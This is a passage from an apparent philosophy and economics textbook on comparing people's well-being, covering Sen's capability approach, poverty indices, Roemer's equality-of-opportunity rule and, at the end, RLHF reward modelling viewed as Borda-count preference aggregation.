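How precisely we must compare people's objections depends on the view we hold. Someone who always satisfies the strongest objection only needs to rank objections across people, without knowing how much stronger one is than another. Limited aggregation requires ratios, such as four lost limbs to one death, and a threshold for how strong a claim must be, relative to a competing claim, to count against it. An ex ante contractualist must also compare people's objections to bearing risks. If Ann fears a one-in-a-thousand chance of death much more than Bob does, the contractualist must decide whether this gives Ann a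 stronger claim or only shows that she is more cautious.

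## Should people be compared by what they are able to do and be?

Whenever we compare people by what they feel or want, we face the doubt about whether Ann's fear of a risk strengthens her claim. From the 1970s on, Amartya Sen argued that such comparisons leave out much of what matters. He rejected welfarism, the view that outcomes should be ranked only by how well off people are in them, and especially the version most economists held, which measures this by utility.

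### What utility leaves out

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, imagined someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. If happiness is the measure, this person is doing well. Measuring the fulfilment of desires doesn't solve the problem, because people who have been treated badly for a long time often lose the courage to want what they cannot get. Robbins had denied that science could compare people's satisfactions. Sen thinks we may well be able to compare the strength of people's desires, but the comparison will be biased towards those confident enough to want a lot.

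Sen accepts that happiness is valuable, but not that it is the only valuable thing. Defenders of preference-satisfaction theories can also reply that they count only rational and well-informed preferences. Sen himself contrasts the desires of the downtrodden with what they would value after "serious and fearless reflection". His objection is therefore weaker against these idealised preferences than against happiness surveys and observed choices, which are the evidence governments usually have.

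People also differ in how much they need. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) considers a man who, because of a disability, gets half as much utility as another person from any given income. A planner who maximises the sum of utilities gives him less money, as the observer behind the veil of ignorance did with Bob. The man might nevertheless be as content as anyone else, because he is cheerful or has low expectations, even though he still can't move about and still gains less utility from extra money.

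| Rule | If he is less happy than others | If he is as content as others |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of utilities | Less money | Less money |
| Rawls's difference principle | No extra money for his disability | No extra money for his disability |
| Leximin applied to utility | More money | Little or nothing extra |
| Equality of basic capabilities | Help with his disability | Help with his disability |

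If we think the man should get help in the second case too, the reason cannot be that he is unhappy, or that the money would add more to his utility than to other people's. Sen thinks the reason is that he is unable to do something basic. A utilitarian can answer that if the man really is content, the money should go to someone who would gain more from it. The example therefore won't persuade a reader who doesn't already think he should get help.

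### Prude, Lewd and one book

Rights raise a different problem for welfarism. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) starts from choices that should be left to the individual however many neighbours object, such as whether to sleep on your back or your belly. His example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy the book, but *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains that he would enjoy corrupting Prude even more.

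| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he himself reads the book.

1. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude should decide. He prefers that nobody read it, so that is better than Prude reading it.
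2. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide. He wants to read it, so Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it.
3. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle that is better.

These three judgements form a circle, so whichever option we choose, another is better. Sen proved that no rule can work for all possible preferences, avoid such circles, satisfy the Pareto principle, and let each of at least two people decide between one pair of options. Unlike Arrow, he did not assume independence of irrelevant alternatives. Even one-way rights, such as a right that protects only Prude's choice not to read, are enough to produce this result, according to the lecture slides *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), which share the title of Sen's paper.

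Comparing the two men's utilities doesn't solve the problem, because the Pareto principle applies however strongly each of them feels. Utilities also don't show whether a preference is about one's own life or somebody else's. Suppose Prude and Lewd had the same utilities for three restaurants where they might eat together as they have for the three outcomes involving the book. It would seem right to follow their shared preference between two of the restaurants, but a welfarist would then have to treat the book the same way, because the utilities are the same.

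The main reply is that rights don't rank outcomes. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people settle some features of the world by exercising their rights, and that any social ranking applies only to what is left. If the two men use their rights separately, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. Both would prefer the reverse, and they can agree to do that instead. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, also in 1974, proposed that a person should be able to waive a right when using it would lead to something he likes less than the result of waiving it. Prude has a reason to waive his right not to read the book, because if he refuses to read it, Lewd will, which is what Prude wants least.

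This agreement would be hard to enforce without invading Prude's privacy, since somebody would have to check that he was really reading. A person who respects others' private choices might also refuse such a bargain. Nozick's reply removes the contradiction, but it allows people to use their rights in ways that leave everyone with an outcome they like less than another available one. Anyone who accepts it must therefore deny that a government may always impose what everybody prefers. Another reply, in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, applies the Pareto principle only to the choice of a code of rights and to what people choose while following it.

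Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that rights and the Pareto principle can still conflict when the options are described from each person's own perspective, with people understanding the same events differently.

### From goods to capabilities

Rawls had already replaced utility with an index of primary goods, which include income, opportunities and the social bases of self-respect. Someone who has learned to be satisfied with poverty still counts as deprived on this index. If leximin were applied to utility, a person who needs champagne and caviar to feel as good as others do after a sandwich and a beer would have a claim to extra money. Rawls avoided this awkward result by holding people responsible for their own aims and tastes.

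But if the disabled man has the same income and liberties as everyone else, he counts as equally well off. Rawls thought such hard cases could distort our moral judgement by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen replied that leaving them out guarantees the opposite mistake. He added that differences in need go far beyond a few hard cases, because health, climate, location, working conditions and body size all affect what people can do with their goods. He called it a kind of "fetishism" to treat goods as the measure of advantage without asking what they do for people. Suppose one of two poor people has a higher income and eats more, but is worse nourished because of a fast metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen says this person is richer but doesn't have the higher standard of living.

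Sen therefore proposed comparing people by their functionings and capabilities. Functionings are what a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) defines capabilities as the doings and beings that people can achieve if they choose. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may be equally undernourished, and so have the same functioning, but they have different capabilities because the person who is fasting could eat.

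Listing a person's capabilities one at a time can overstate their freedom. A woman might be able to take a full-time job or care for her sick mother, but not both. Her capability is better described as the set of combinations open to her.

The capability approach also helps explain why richer countries set higher poverty lines. Adam Smith noticed that the clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame depend on local custom. Keeping up with friends and following the news also cost more where most people own televisions and cars. A British minister, Rhodes Boyson, told Parliament in 1984 that people on the American poverty line earned more than 50 times the average Indian income, and suggested that richer people liked to believe in poverty because it reassured them that they weren't poor. Sen answered that no psychological explanation is needed, because the same capabilities can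 require a higher income in a richer society.

Sen never drew up a final list of valuable capabilities, because he thought the choice should depend on the purpose and the society. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* describes this as deliberate "under-theorization", which drew criticism and led the philosopher Martha Nussbaum to develop her own theory. She lists ten capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She argues that a just society must bring everyone up to a threshold level of each, so a person without political rights has a complaint however much money they have.

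According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, Alison Jaggar objects that Nussbaum pays too little attention to unequal power. This is a serious concern for any list of capabilities meant to represent people who had no part in writing it. Sen's approach lets a society debate its own list, but the powerful may dominate that debate too.

Nussbaum's thresholds also don't settle what a government should do when it can't meet all of them. If Ann falls short in health and Bob in education, and the government has money to help only one of them, it needs some way to compare the two shortfalls.

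### Putting weights on different capabilities

To build an index of capabilities, we have to decide how much one capability is worth in terms of another. Suppose one person scores 6 for health and 5 for income, while another scores 3 for health and 6 for income. If a unit of health is worth w units of income, the first person is better off whenever w is greater than 1/3. Now suppose the first person scores 7 for health and 2 for income, while the second scores 2 for health and 9 for income. The first person is then better off only if w is greater than 1.4. If we agree only that w lies between 0.5 and 2, we can rank the two people in the first case but not in the second. Sen had used the same method for exchange rates between people's utilities.

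Sen says the weights can come from a person's own values or from the standards of that person's society, and he thinks the choice should depend on what we want to know. For their 1985 book *Poor Britain*, Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley used questionnaires to find out which things people considered necessary, and found considerable agreement. By that standard, about five million adults and two and a half million children in Britain lived below the minimum. But people can agree about what belongs in a minimum without agreeing about how much education makes up for a given loss of health.

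Critics often accuse Sen of paternalism for setting people's utilities aside. He answers that valuing something is different from desiring or enjoying it, so a person's considered view of her own life may differ from her utilities. He thinks a planner can fairly be accused of paternalism only for overriding that considered view. This answers critics who would measure well-being by pleasure or observed choice, but it doesn't answer the charge when people's considered views conflict with the index.

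### When having more of everything is not enough

Two principles for comparing well-being seem equally safe but can contradict each other. According to the dominance principle, a person who has more of every valuable thing than another person is better off, whatever weights those things are given. The second principle is that a person is better off in the situation they prefer, at least if the preference is informed and considered.

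Suppose only health and income matter, and a pair such as (7, 2) gives a person's health first and income second. Ann prefers (7, 2) to (2, 9) because she cares a lot about health. Bob prefers (1, 8) to (8, 3) because he cares a lot about income.

1. Ann at (7, 2) is better off than Ann at (2, 9), because she prefers it.
2. Ann at (2, 9) is better off than Bob at (1, 8), because she has more health and more income.
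3. Bob at (1, 8) is better off than Bob at (8, 3), because he prefers it.
4. Bob at (8, 3) is better off than Ann at (7, 2), because he has more of both.

So Ann at (7, 2) is better off than Bob at (8, 3), who is better off than Ann at (7, 2). We got a similar circle from Olga and Neil's preferences between academic and banking careers, but only by also comparing what different people would prefer if they were each other. Here we need only Ann's preferences about her own life and Bob's about his.

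No single set of weights is consistent with both preferences. We would have to count a unit of health as worth more than 1.4 units of income to agree with Ann, and less than about 0.71 to agree with Bob. If we add the scores with equal weights, (2, 9) and (8, 3) each come to 11 and the other two come to 9, which goes against both people's preferences.

A single index of capabilities satisfies dominance but violates the principle that a person is always better off with what that person prefers. Fleurbaey's equivalent income follows each person's preferences but guarantees dominance only between people with the same preferences, which is why Dana could count as worse off than Eli although she had the same illness and $5,000 more. A hedonist isn't committed to either principle, because pleasure need not follow what people have or what they prefer.

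### How much a partial ranking decides

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen accepts an incomplete ranking. Reasonable people weigh things differently, so we should rank one situation above another only when it ranks higher under every reasonable weighting. We can then agree that a famine is worse than the alternatives without agreeing on a complete ranking of societies.

If the reasonable values of w run from 0.5 to 2, this approach keeps steps 2 and 4 and leaves steps 1 and 3 undecided, which breaks the circle. It does not overrule Ann's preference for (7, 2), but it doesn't accept that preference as proof that she is better off with it. Allowing gaps in the ranking would not break the circle if we still insisted on both principles, because each step is a definite claim.

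Dominance becomes less useful as we add dimensions. If health and income were unrelated, one person would have more of both in half of all randomly chosen pairs. With ten unrelated dimensions, one person would have more of everything in only 1 pair out of 512. In reality, people who do well in one respect often do well in others, so the share should be higher.

Decancq and Nys (2018), in *Non-parametric well-being comparisons*, tested this with an online survey of a non-representative sample of 2,260 people in the United States. They measured each person's health and monthly consumption, then asked them to choose between their own situation and a series of hypothetical ones. Each choice narrowed the range of situations that the person might consider exactly as good as their own.

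| Rule for saying that one person is better off | Pairs of people it ranks |
|---|---|
| More consumption and better health | 54.8% |
| Respect both people's preferences at every level of health | 19.2% |
| Respect both people's preferences, but only at full health | 51.1% |

The second rule ranks one person above another only if he would certainly prefer, to his own situation, every combination of health and consumption that she might find at least as good as hers. Decancq and Nys think this is minimal enough to fit every preference-based measure they know of. The third rule considers only combinations with full health. If they had known everyone's preferences exactly, it would have ranked every pair, because it would then have compared equivalent incomes. But using this rule requires accepting full health as the reference.

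Some gaps come from incomplete information. Adding one question to each series let Decancq and Nys rank between 3 and 5 per cent more of the pairs. Other gaps would remain even with perfect information, because people who value health and consumption differently can disagree about how their situations compare.

These figures are for random pairs of people. Sen expects partial rankings to work best when we compare the very rich with the very poor, or when a society improves in every respect. A government that must choose between a clinic and a school will usually find that each option is better in some way, so it will still need weights. Sen also argues that an overall verdict isn't always worth having. If nutrition has improved and housing has worsened, it may be more useful to know both facts than to combine them.

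### Two indices that governments use

The United Nations Development Programme has published the Human Development Index since 1990. The index measures health by life expectancy, education by years of schooling, and income by national income per person. The Programme converts each into a score from 0 to 1, taking the logarithm of income first so that an extra dollar counts for less in a richer country. Since 2010 the index has been the geometric mean of the three scores, which is the cube root of their product.

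A country that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three dimensions has an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0.545. A country that scores 0.6 in all three gets 0.6 by either method. The geometric mean therefore favours balanced development, though a high score in one dimension can still make up for a low score in another.

Moving the zero of a scale can change the ranking, as it can with the product of people's utilities. Life expectancy scores 0 at 20 years and 1 at 85. Suppose two countries have the same education score. The first has a life expectancy of 72 and an income score of 0.4, and the second has a life expectancy of 53 and an income score of 0.65. Their life expectancy scores are 0.80 and 0.51. Multiplying these by the income scores gives 0.32 and 0.33, so the second country ranks higher. If the life expectancy scale started at 30 years, the products would be 0.31 and 0.27,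 and the first would rank higher. We therefore need to justify the choice of zero as well as the weights.

The geometric mean also poorly describes how most people weigh health against money. For 71.9 per cent of Decancq and Nys's respondents, no choice of weights made a geometric mean of health and consumption fit their answers. The index therefore can't be said to follow each person's own priorities, but this doesn't show that the index is wrong, since its purpose is to compare countries by a common standard. National averages also don't reflect inequality within a country, so the programme publishes an inequality-adjusted version as well.

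The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a method that counts each person's deprivations. Suppose there are four dimensions, and three people are deprived in 0, 2 and 3 of them. We classify a person as poor if they are deprived in at least 2.

1. Two of the three people are poor, so the proportion of poor people is 2/3.
2. The poor are deprived in 2/4 and 3/4 of the dimensions, which is 5/8 on average.
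3. The index is 2/3 × 5/8 = 5/12. This is also the number of deprivations among the poor, 5, divided by the 12 that would be possible if everyone were deprived in everything.

If the second person becomes deprived in a third dimension, the index rises to 6/12, even though the proportion of poor people stays at 2/3. The method needs only a yes-or-no answer in each dimension, so it can include things like access to electricity that have no natural scale. But it treats someone just below the line the same as someone far below it.

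The United Nations Development Programme and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative publish the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which has ten indicators grouped under health, education and living standards. Each group has a weight of one third, and a person counts as poor if their weighted deprivations add up to at least one third. The indicators mostly record functionings, such as whether someone is undernourished, so they can't distinguish people who fast from people who starve. This rarely matters for very poor households, since few of them go without food or schooling by choice.

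The cutoff can also make the index show less poverty when the worst-off person becomes more deprived. Suppose the second person in the example escapes one deprivation and the third, who was already the worst off, becomes deprived in all four dimensions. The three people are then deprived in 0, 1 and 4 dimensions. The number of deprivations is still 5, but the second person no longer counts as poor, so the index falls from 5/12 to 4/12.

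## How much should people's responsibility for their situation count?

Sen distinguished the person who fasts from the person who starves by asking what each could have done. People's choices may also affect what others owe them. Suppose Bob is poor because his village had no school, and Cat is equally poor because she prefers to work only half the year. A planner who looks only at how well off they are must treat their claims as equal, but many people think Bob has the stronger claim.

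### From equal welfare to equal opportunity

As Roemer and Trannoy (2013) recount in *Equality of opportunity*, Rawls had already made people responsible for their own plans of life. In 1981 Ronald Dworkin went further and argued that equal welfare was the wrong aim. It would mean giving extra money to people with expensive tastes, and he thought we owe them nothing extra if they identify with those tastes. He made an exception for cravings they would rather be rid of, such as addictions. He wanted to equalise resources instead, among which he counted talents and health.

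Richard Arneson agreed in 1989 that equal welfare was the wrong aim, but he kept welfare as the measure. He proposed giving everyone an equal opportunity for welfare and accepting the differences that result from their choices.

In the same year, G. A. Cohen argued that Dworkin had drawn the line in the wrong place. Suppose a boy grows up poor, struggles in a badly funded school and comes to dislike education. As an adult he identifies with this dislike and earns little. Dworkin would presumably hold him responsible for his low wage, but Cohen would not, because the boy's poverty produced the dislike. Cohen considers an inequality just only if it results from choices for which we can sensibly hold people responsible.

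The schoolboy is a strong case against Dworkin, but it is hard to limit what Cohen's view excuses. Every preference has causes, and if a cause were enough to excuse a person, nobody would be responsible for anything. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, a critic of these views, named them "luck egalitarianism" in 1999.

### Roemer's rule

In 1993 John Roemer proposed a way to calculate which policy best equalises opportunities once a society has decided what people are responsible for. He uses five terms.

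- The objective is what people are trying to achieve, such as a good income or a long life.
- Circumstances are things beyond a person's control that affect the objective, such as sex, race and parents' education.
- A type is a group of people with the same circumstances.
- Effort consists of the choices for which society holds people responsible.
- A policy is something the government can vary, such as a tax schedule or a health budget.

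Roemer measures effort by a person's rank within their type. Suppose Jack comes from an advantaged type and Jill from a disadvantaged one. Jack studies 20 hours a week, more than 60 per cent of his type do, and Jill studies 12 hours, more than 60 per cent of hers do. Roemer counts their efforts as equal. He argues that if people of Jill's type study less because of their circumstances, she should not lose out for belonging to that type. The philosopher Brian Barry thought people should be rewarded for absolute effort, which favours Jack.

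Researchers can rarely observe effort, so they usually infer it. If everyone in a type faces the same policy and more effort always brings more income, the person at the type's 60th percentile of income is also at its 60th percentile of effort. This method counts good luck and unmeasured circumstances as effort.

Roemer's rule has three steps.

1. At each effort rank, find the type with the lowest outcome.
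2. Average these lowest outcomes over all the ranks.
3. Choose the policy that gives the highest average.

In symbols, the planner chooses the policy φ that maximises

∫₀¹ min_t v_t(π, φ) dπ

where v_t(π, φ) is the outcome for people of type t at effort rank π.

Suppose there are two types of equal size, and in each type half the people make a low effort and half make a high effort. The table gives the outcomes under three policies.

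| Policy | Disadvantaged type, low and high effort | Advantaged type, low and high effort | Average of all outcomes | Roemer's rule | Lowest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 and 6 | 8 and 12 | 7.25 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Q | 5 and 8 | 6 and 9 | 7 | 6.5 | 5 |
| R | 5.5 and 6 | 6 and 7 | 6.125 | 5.75 | 5.5 |

A planner who maximises the average picks P, and one who follows maximin picks R. One who follows Roemer's rule picks Q, because R gives disadvantaged people who make little effort only 0.5 more than Q does, and gives those who make a high effort 2 less.

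Roemer and Trannoy apply the rule to an imaginary health service with $3,000 to spend per person. A quarter of the population is poor. Both rich and poor people get cancer, but only the poor get tuberculosis, and healthier habits make both diseases less likely. To maximise average life expectancy, the service should spend $1,915 on each case of cancer and $10,571 on each case of tuberculosis. Under Roemer's rule, it should spend $686 and $13,027 instead. The life expectancy of the rich is then less than a year longer than that of the poor at the same effort rank. People with healthier habits still live longer than others of their type.

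### Compensation and neutral reward

Fleurbaey and Walter Bossert showed that two principles about responsibility can conflict. The compensation principle requires equal outcomes for people who make the same choices in matters they are responsible for. Under the neutral reward principle, the government should not give people more or less because of those choices.

Suppose wages depend only on circumstances and hours only on choice. One type earns $10 an hour and the other $20, and within each type some people work 10 hours and others 30. To equalise incomes among those who work 10 hours, the government must give the low-wage worker $100 more than the high-wage worker. Among those who work 30 hours, the difference must be $300. But neutral reward requires the same transfer for everyone with the same wage, however long they work, so no set of transfers satisfies both principles.

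Fleurbaey and François Maniquet developed two compromises. The table shows the resulting incomes, assuming there is one worker of each kind, the transfers add up to zero and nobody changes their hours.

| | $10 wage, 10 hours | $10 wage, 30 hours | $20 wage, 10 hours | $20 wage, 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before transfers | $100 | $300 | $200 | $600 |
| Egalitarian equivalence | $200 | $400 | $200 | $400 |
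| Conditional equality | $150 | $350 | $150 | $550 |

Under egalitarian equivalence, the planner asks what transfer would give each person their actual income if they worked their actual hours at a reference wage, here $10. She sets people's incomes so that this imaginary transfer is the same for everyone. People who work equal hours then have equal incomes, but among those with the higher wage, only the person who works 30 hours pays anything.

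Under conditional equality, she picks a reference number of hours, here 10, and chooses transfers that would equalise incomes if everyone worked that long. Transfers then depend only on the wage, so they are neutral. However, a $200 gap remains between the people who work 30 hours. If she chose 30 hours as the reference instead, that gap would close, but one would open between the people who work 10.

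Roemer and Trannoy object that neutral reward assumes a natural starting point. The principle leaves incomes to the market when everyone has the same circumstances, but markets depend on property rights that the state creates and enforces. They also warn that planners may treat the hours people work as free choices when circumstances have influenced them.

### Before or after effort is known

Writers on this subject use "ex ante" and "ex post" for comparisons made before and after we know people's effort, rather than before and after a risk resolves. Ex ante equality requires all types to have equally good prospects. Ex post equality requires people who make the same effort to have equal outcomes.

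Suppose that under policy S, one type gets 4 for low effort and 10 for high effort, while the other gets 6 and 8. Both types average 7, so if we judge prospects by their averages, S achieves ex ante equality. But the types differ by 2 at each level of effort, so S does not achieve ex post equality. Anyone who dislikes risk would rather belong to the second type, which is a reason to doubt that averages fully describe people's opportunities.

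The choice of approach can change which policy is selected. Dirk Van de gaer proposed maximising the average outcome of the type with the lowest average. His rule gives S a score of 7 and Q a score of 6.5, so it selects S. Roemer's rule takes the lower outcome at each level of effort, which gives S a score of 6, so it selects Q. The two rules agree whenever one type is the worst off at every effort rank.

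### How much inequality circumstances explain

Ferreira, Peragine and colleagues (2026), in *Global Estimates of Opportunity and Mobility*, analyse 196 household surveys from 72 countries that together have about two thirds of the world's population. Each survey records at least five of seven circumstances: sex, ethnicity, place of birth, and each parent's education and occupation. For their preferred measure, which is ex ante, they predict each person's income from that person's circumstances. They then measure inequality in the predicted incomes with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income. They divide this by the Gini coefficient of actual incomes to get the share of inequality due to measured circumstances.

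The mean share is 40.9 per cent. These are some of the estimates based on household income.

| Country and year of data | Share of income inequality |
|---|---|
| Denmark, 2011 | 18.9% |
| Denmark, 2019 | 26.9% |
| United Kingdom, 2011 | 29.5% |
| Germany, 2019 | 31.3% |
| United States, 2014 | 41.6% |
| China, 2018 | 44.1% |
| India, 2012 | 53.0% |
| Brazil, 2014 | 65.7% |
| South Africa, 2017 | 76.7% |

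Most of the African surveys record consumption instead of income, so we can't easily compare those countries with the rest. Ferreira and colleagues' ex post estimates are usually similar to their ex ante ones, but China's ex post share is 58.8 per cent.

Types can account for a high share of inequality even when opportunities aren't very unequal. In our example, they account for 29 per cent of the inequality under Q and 67 per cent under R. But R has so little inequality overall that the gap between the types' averages is smaller, at 0.75 compared with 1 under Q.

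The estimates are usually lower bounds because no survey records every circumstance. In one comparison of European countries, Swedish men were grouped into three types by their parents' education, and circumstances explained only about 4 per cent of income inequality. Another study of Swedish men used different data and 1,152 types, based also on parents' income, family structure, IQ and body mass at 18. In that study, circumstances explained roughly 20 to 40 per cent of inequality on the same measure.

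Including more circumstances does not always raise estimates of inequality of opportunity. *Locally Robust Inference with Outcomes Predicted by Machine Learning* (2026) measures inequality of opportunity in Spain from eight circumstances, with data on 27,301 people. Using all 15 circumstances in the survey barely changes the estimates. This could mean that the first eight capture most of what matters, or that the survey leaves out something important.

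Two problems can make estimates too high. If researchers divide a small sample into thousands of types, chance differences between tiny groups look like effects of circumstances. Ferreira and colleagues reduce this error by using machine learning to find divisions that also predict the incomes of people outside the sample. The other problem is moral. If people with educated parents tend to have higher IQs, an estimate based on parents' education includes part of the effect of IQ. Someone who thinks people deserve what their intelligence earns will consider that estimate too high. Roemer and Trannoy report one attempt to set an upper bound by counting every lasting personal trait as a circumstance. The share of wage inequality among American men due to circumstances could then be anywhere from 10 to 95 per cent.

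Even with an exact figure, a government would still have to decide how much average income to give up for more equal opportunities. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) represents this choice with a single parameter and applies it to birth cohorts and regions in the United States. Which cohorts and regions rank higher depends heavily on the parameter's value.

### Where to draw the line

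Roemer lets each society draw the line between circumstances and effort. In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* (Roemer 2024), he describes his theory as a tool for making policies that fit a society's own view of responsibility. He accepts that every action has a matching brain state but still holds people responsible for what they do after calm, conscious thought. When a co-author suggested using brain scans as circumstances in a study, Roemer objected. He argued that showing a person had no responsibility for an action would require a theory of what caused it, in addition to the brain state that goes with it.

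Roemer counts everything a child does below an age of consent, perhaps 16, as a result of circumstances. If skills at 16 largely determine income at 30, most of the inequality among adults calls for compensation. Roemer accepts this and concludes that governments should act early, for example by paying for early-childhood education.

If society decides which factors count as circumstances and which as effort, planners can work without first solving the problem of free will, but society's prejudices also affect the results. Suppose most people believe that women freely choose badly paid work. A planner who follows this belief will leave sex off the list of circumstances and treat the whole pay gap between men and women as a difference in effort, so she could overlook discrimination even if her calculations are correct.

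A theory of fair competition can also leave out the people who depend on the winners. Roemer does not want professional basketball teams to give short players an equal chance, because millions of fans would be worse off. He thinks admission to medical school should reflect both merit and opportunity, but that surgeons should pass their final examinations on merit alone.

### Imprudence and rewards for effort

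Anderson and Samuel Scheffler object that luck egalitarians pay too much attention to individual choice. Strict luck egalitarianism implies that a motorcyclist who crashes after choosing not to wear a helmet is owed no treatment. Anderson and Scheffler defend "democratic equality", which requires treating everyone with equal dignity and respect. Roemer and Trannoy reply that disadvantages from childhood are far more urgent than such cases, and that people can hardly treat each other as equals while luck makes some vastly richer than others. This is a good reason to address childhood disadvantages first, but it doesn't settle whether a hospital should treat the motorcyclist.

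Anderson and the philosopher Norman Daniels also worry that officials would have to ask intrusive questions about people's choices. Roemer answers that a government can limit itself to policies that don't require such questions. In the health example, the ministry needs data from a sample of the population to set its budget, but each hospital then spends the same on every patient with a given disease, whatever their habits or background.

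That policy is lenient toward imprudent people, but Roemer's rule doesn't guarantee this. Suppose another policy gives the disadvantaged type 1 for low effort and 13 for high effort, and gives the advantaged type 2 and 14. It scores 7, higher than Q's 6.5, even though it leaves everyone who makes little effort with almost nothing.

We can avoid this result by replacing the simple average in the rule with

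(average of m^p)^(1/p)

where m is the lowest outcome at each effort rank and p is at most 1. If p is 1, this is Roemer's original rule. Lower values give more weight to people who make little effort, and as p falls without limit the rule becomes maximin. With p at −1, the harsh policy scores only 1.9 and Q scores 6.2. R overtakes Q once p falls below about −4.2. P never beats Q, because Q gives the disadvantaged type more at both levels of effort.

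Roemer and Trannoy do not choose a value of p, because they know of no theory that settles how much reward effort deserves. Aristotle recommended rewards in proportion to effort, but Roemer and Trannoy point out that the result depends on the units in which we measure effort and outcomes. Cohen suggested limiting even fair inequalities if they are large enough to damage the sense of community.

### What the rule must compare

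Roemer's rule requires outcomes whose levels can be compared across types, because it finds the lowest outcome at each rank, and whose units can be compared, because it averages those lowest outcomes. Most values of p other than 1 also require a meaningful zero. Income and years of life meet these requirements, which is why Roemer and Trannoy prefer such narrow objectives to utility. A health ministry can equalise opportunities for a long life without deciding how much each year is worth to the person living it.

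Someone still has to make that decision when the ministries of health and labour compete for the same money. A common unit can also hide differences in need. If Bob's disability means he needs twice as much money as Ann to live equally well, giving them equal chances of a high income does not give them equal chances of a good life. Egalitarian equivalence needs less information, because it compares each person's situation only with the situation that same person would have under the reference circumstances. But the planner has to choose those circumstances, and different choices generally lead to different rankings of policies.

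## What objective should an AI system that affects many people be given?

A company that trains a chatbot faces a planner's problem, because one system will answer millions of people who want different things. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading AI laboratories use a three-step method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

1. Raters see a question and two possible answers, and say which answer they prefer.
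2. The company fits a reward model to these choices. This is a program that gives every answer a single score, called its reward.
3. The company trains the chatbot to give answers with higher rewards, while limiting how far it moves from its earlier behaviour.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer z depends only on the difference between their rewards:

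P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y)))

Equal rewards give a 50 per cent chance, and a difference of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely.

Suppose a company fits a reward model to the choices of 100 raters, 60 of whom choose y over z. The best fit puts y's reward about 0.4 above z's. If every rater was unsure and had a 60 per cent chance of picking y, the company has recovered a shared opinion. If 60 raters firmly want y and 40 firmly want z, the fit is the same, but the company has decided a conflict between them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, therefore treat fitting a reward model as a way of aggregating preferences, even when the company thinks of it as statistics.

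### Reward training as a Borda count

The Borda count, the points system described under Arrow's theorem, gives an answer one point each time a rater ranks it above another answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard reward training ranks answers in the same order as their Borda counts. They assumed unlimited comparisons, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any reward.

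The proof by Halpern and colleagues uses the fact that, at the best fit, slightly raising or lowering one answer's reward doesn't improve the fit. This is true only if the answer's predicted share of comparisons won equals the share it actually wins. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted share, so it must also have a higher actual share, which is its Borda count on a scale from 0 to 1.

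Suppose 51 raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 49 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Points from the 51 | Points from the 49 | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 102 | 0 | 102 | 0 |
| B | 51 | 98 | 149 | 0.71 |
| C | 0 | 49 | 49 | −0.80 |

B wins, although a majority of 51 to 49 prefers A to B and the same majority prefers A to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from the Borda count. The fitted rewards imply that 67 per cent of raters prefer B to A, when only 49 per cent do. They match B's overall win rate of 74.5 per cent but give the wrong percentage for every pair.

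Training the chatbot then magnifies the difference. In the ideal case, it multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(k × reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where k is larger if the company lets the chatbot move further from its starting probabilities. If the three answers start out equally likely, B's probability rises to 58 per cent when k is 1 and to 97 per cent when k is 5.

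Nobody ranks C first, but without C, A would beat B by 51 to 49. Everyone ranks C just below B, so C could be a slightly worse paraphrase of B. Chatbots produce many paraphrases, and Halpern and colleagues warn that rewards can depend on how many versions of an answer happened to be in the sample. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a 2025 result that suitably reweighting the comparisons makes Bradley-Terry training robust to such copies.

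The result also depends on how the company prepares its data. Many companies first take a majority vote on each pair of answers and discard the minority's choices. A then wins two contests, B one and C none, so A gets the highest reward. This step, even if an engineer intends it only to clean the data, changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win.

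Raters can also gain by lying. If the 51 pretend to rank C above B, the totals become 102 for A, 100 for C and 98 for B, and their favourite wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) looks for rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, in which the company picks one rater at random and follows that rater's preferences. A then has a 51 per cent chance of winning and B has 49 per cent. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, but an answer that everyone ranks second can never win.

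One advantage of the Borda count is that it tends to select answers that most people find acceptable and marks down answers that many people hate. Critics usually complain that it also rewards bland answers.

### What comparisons leave out

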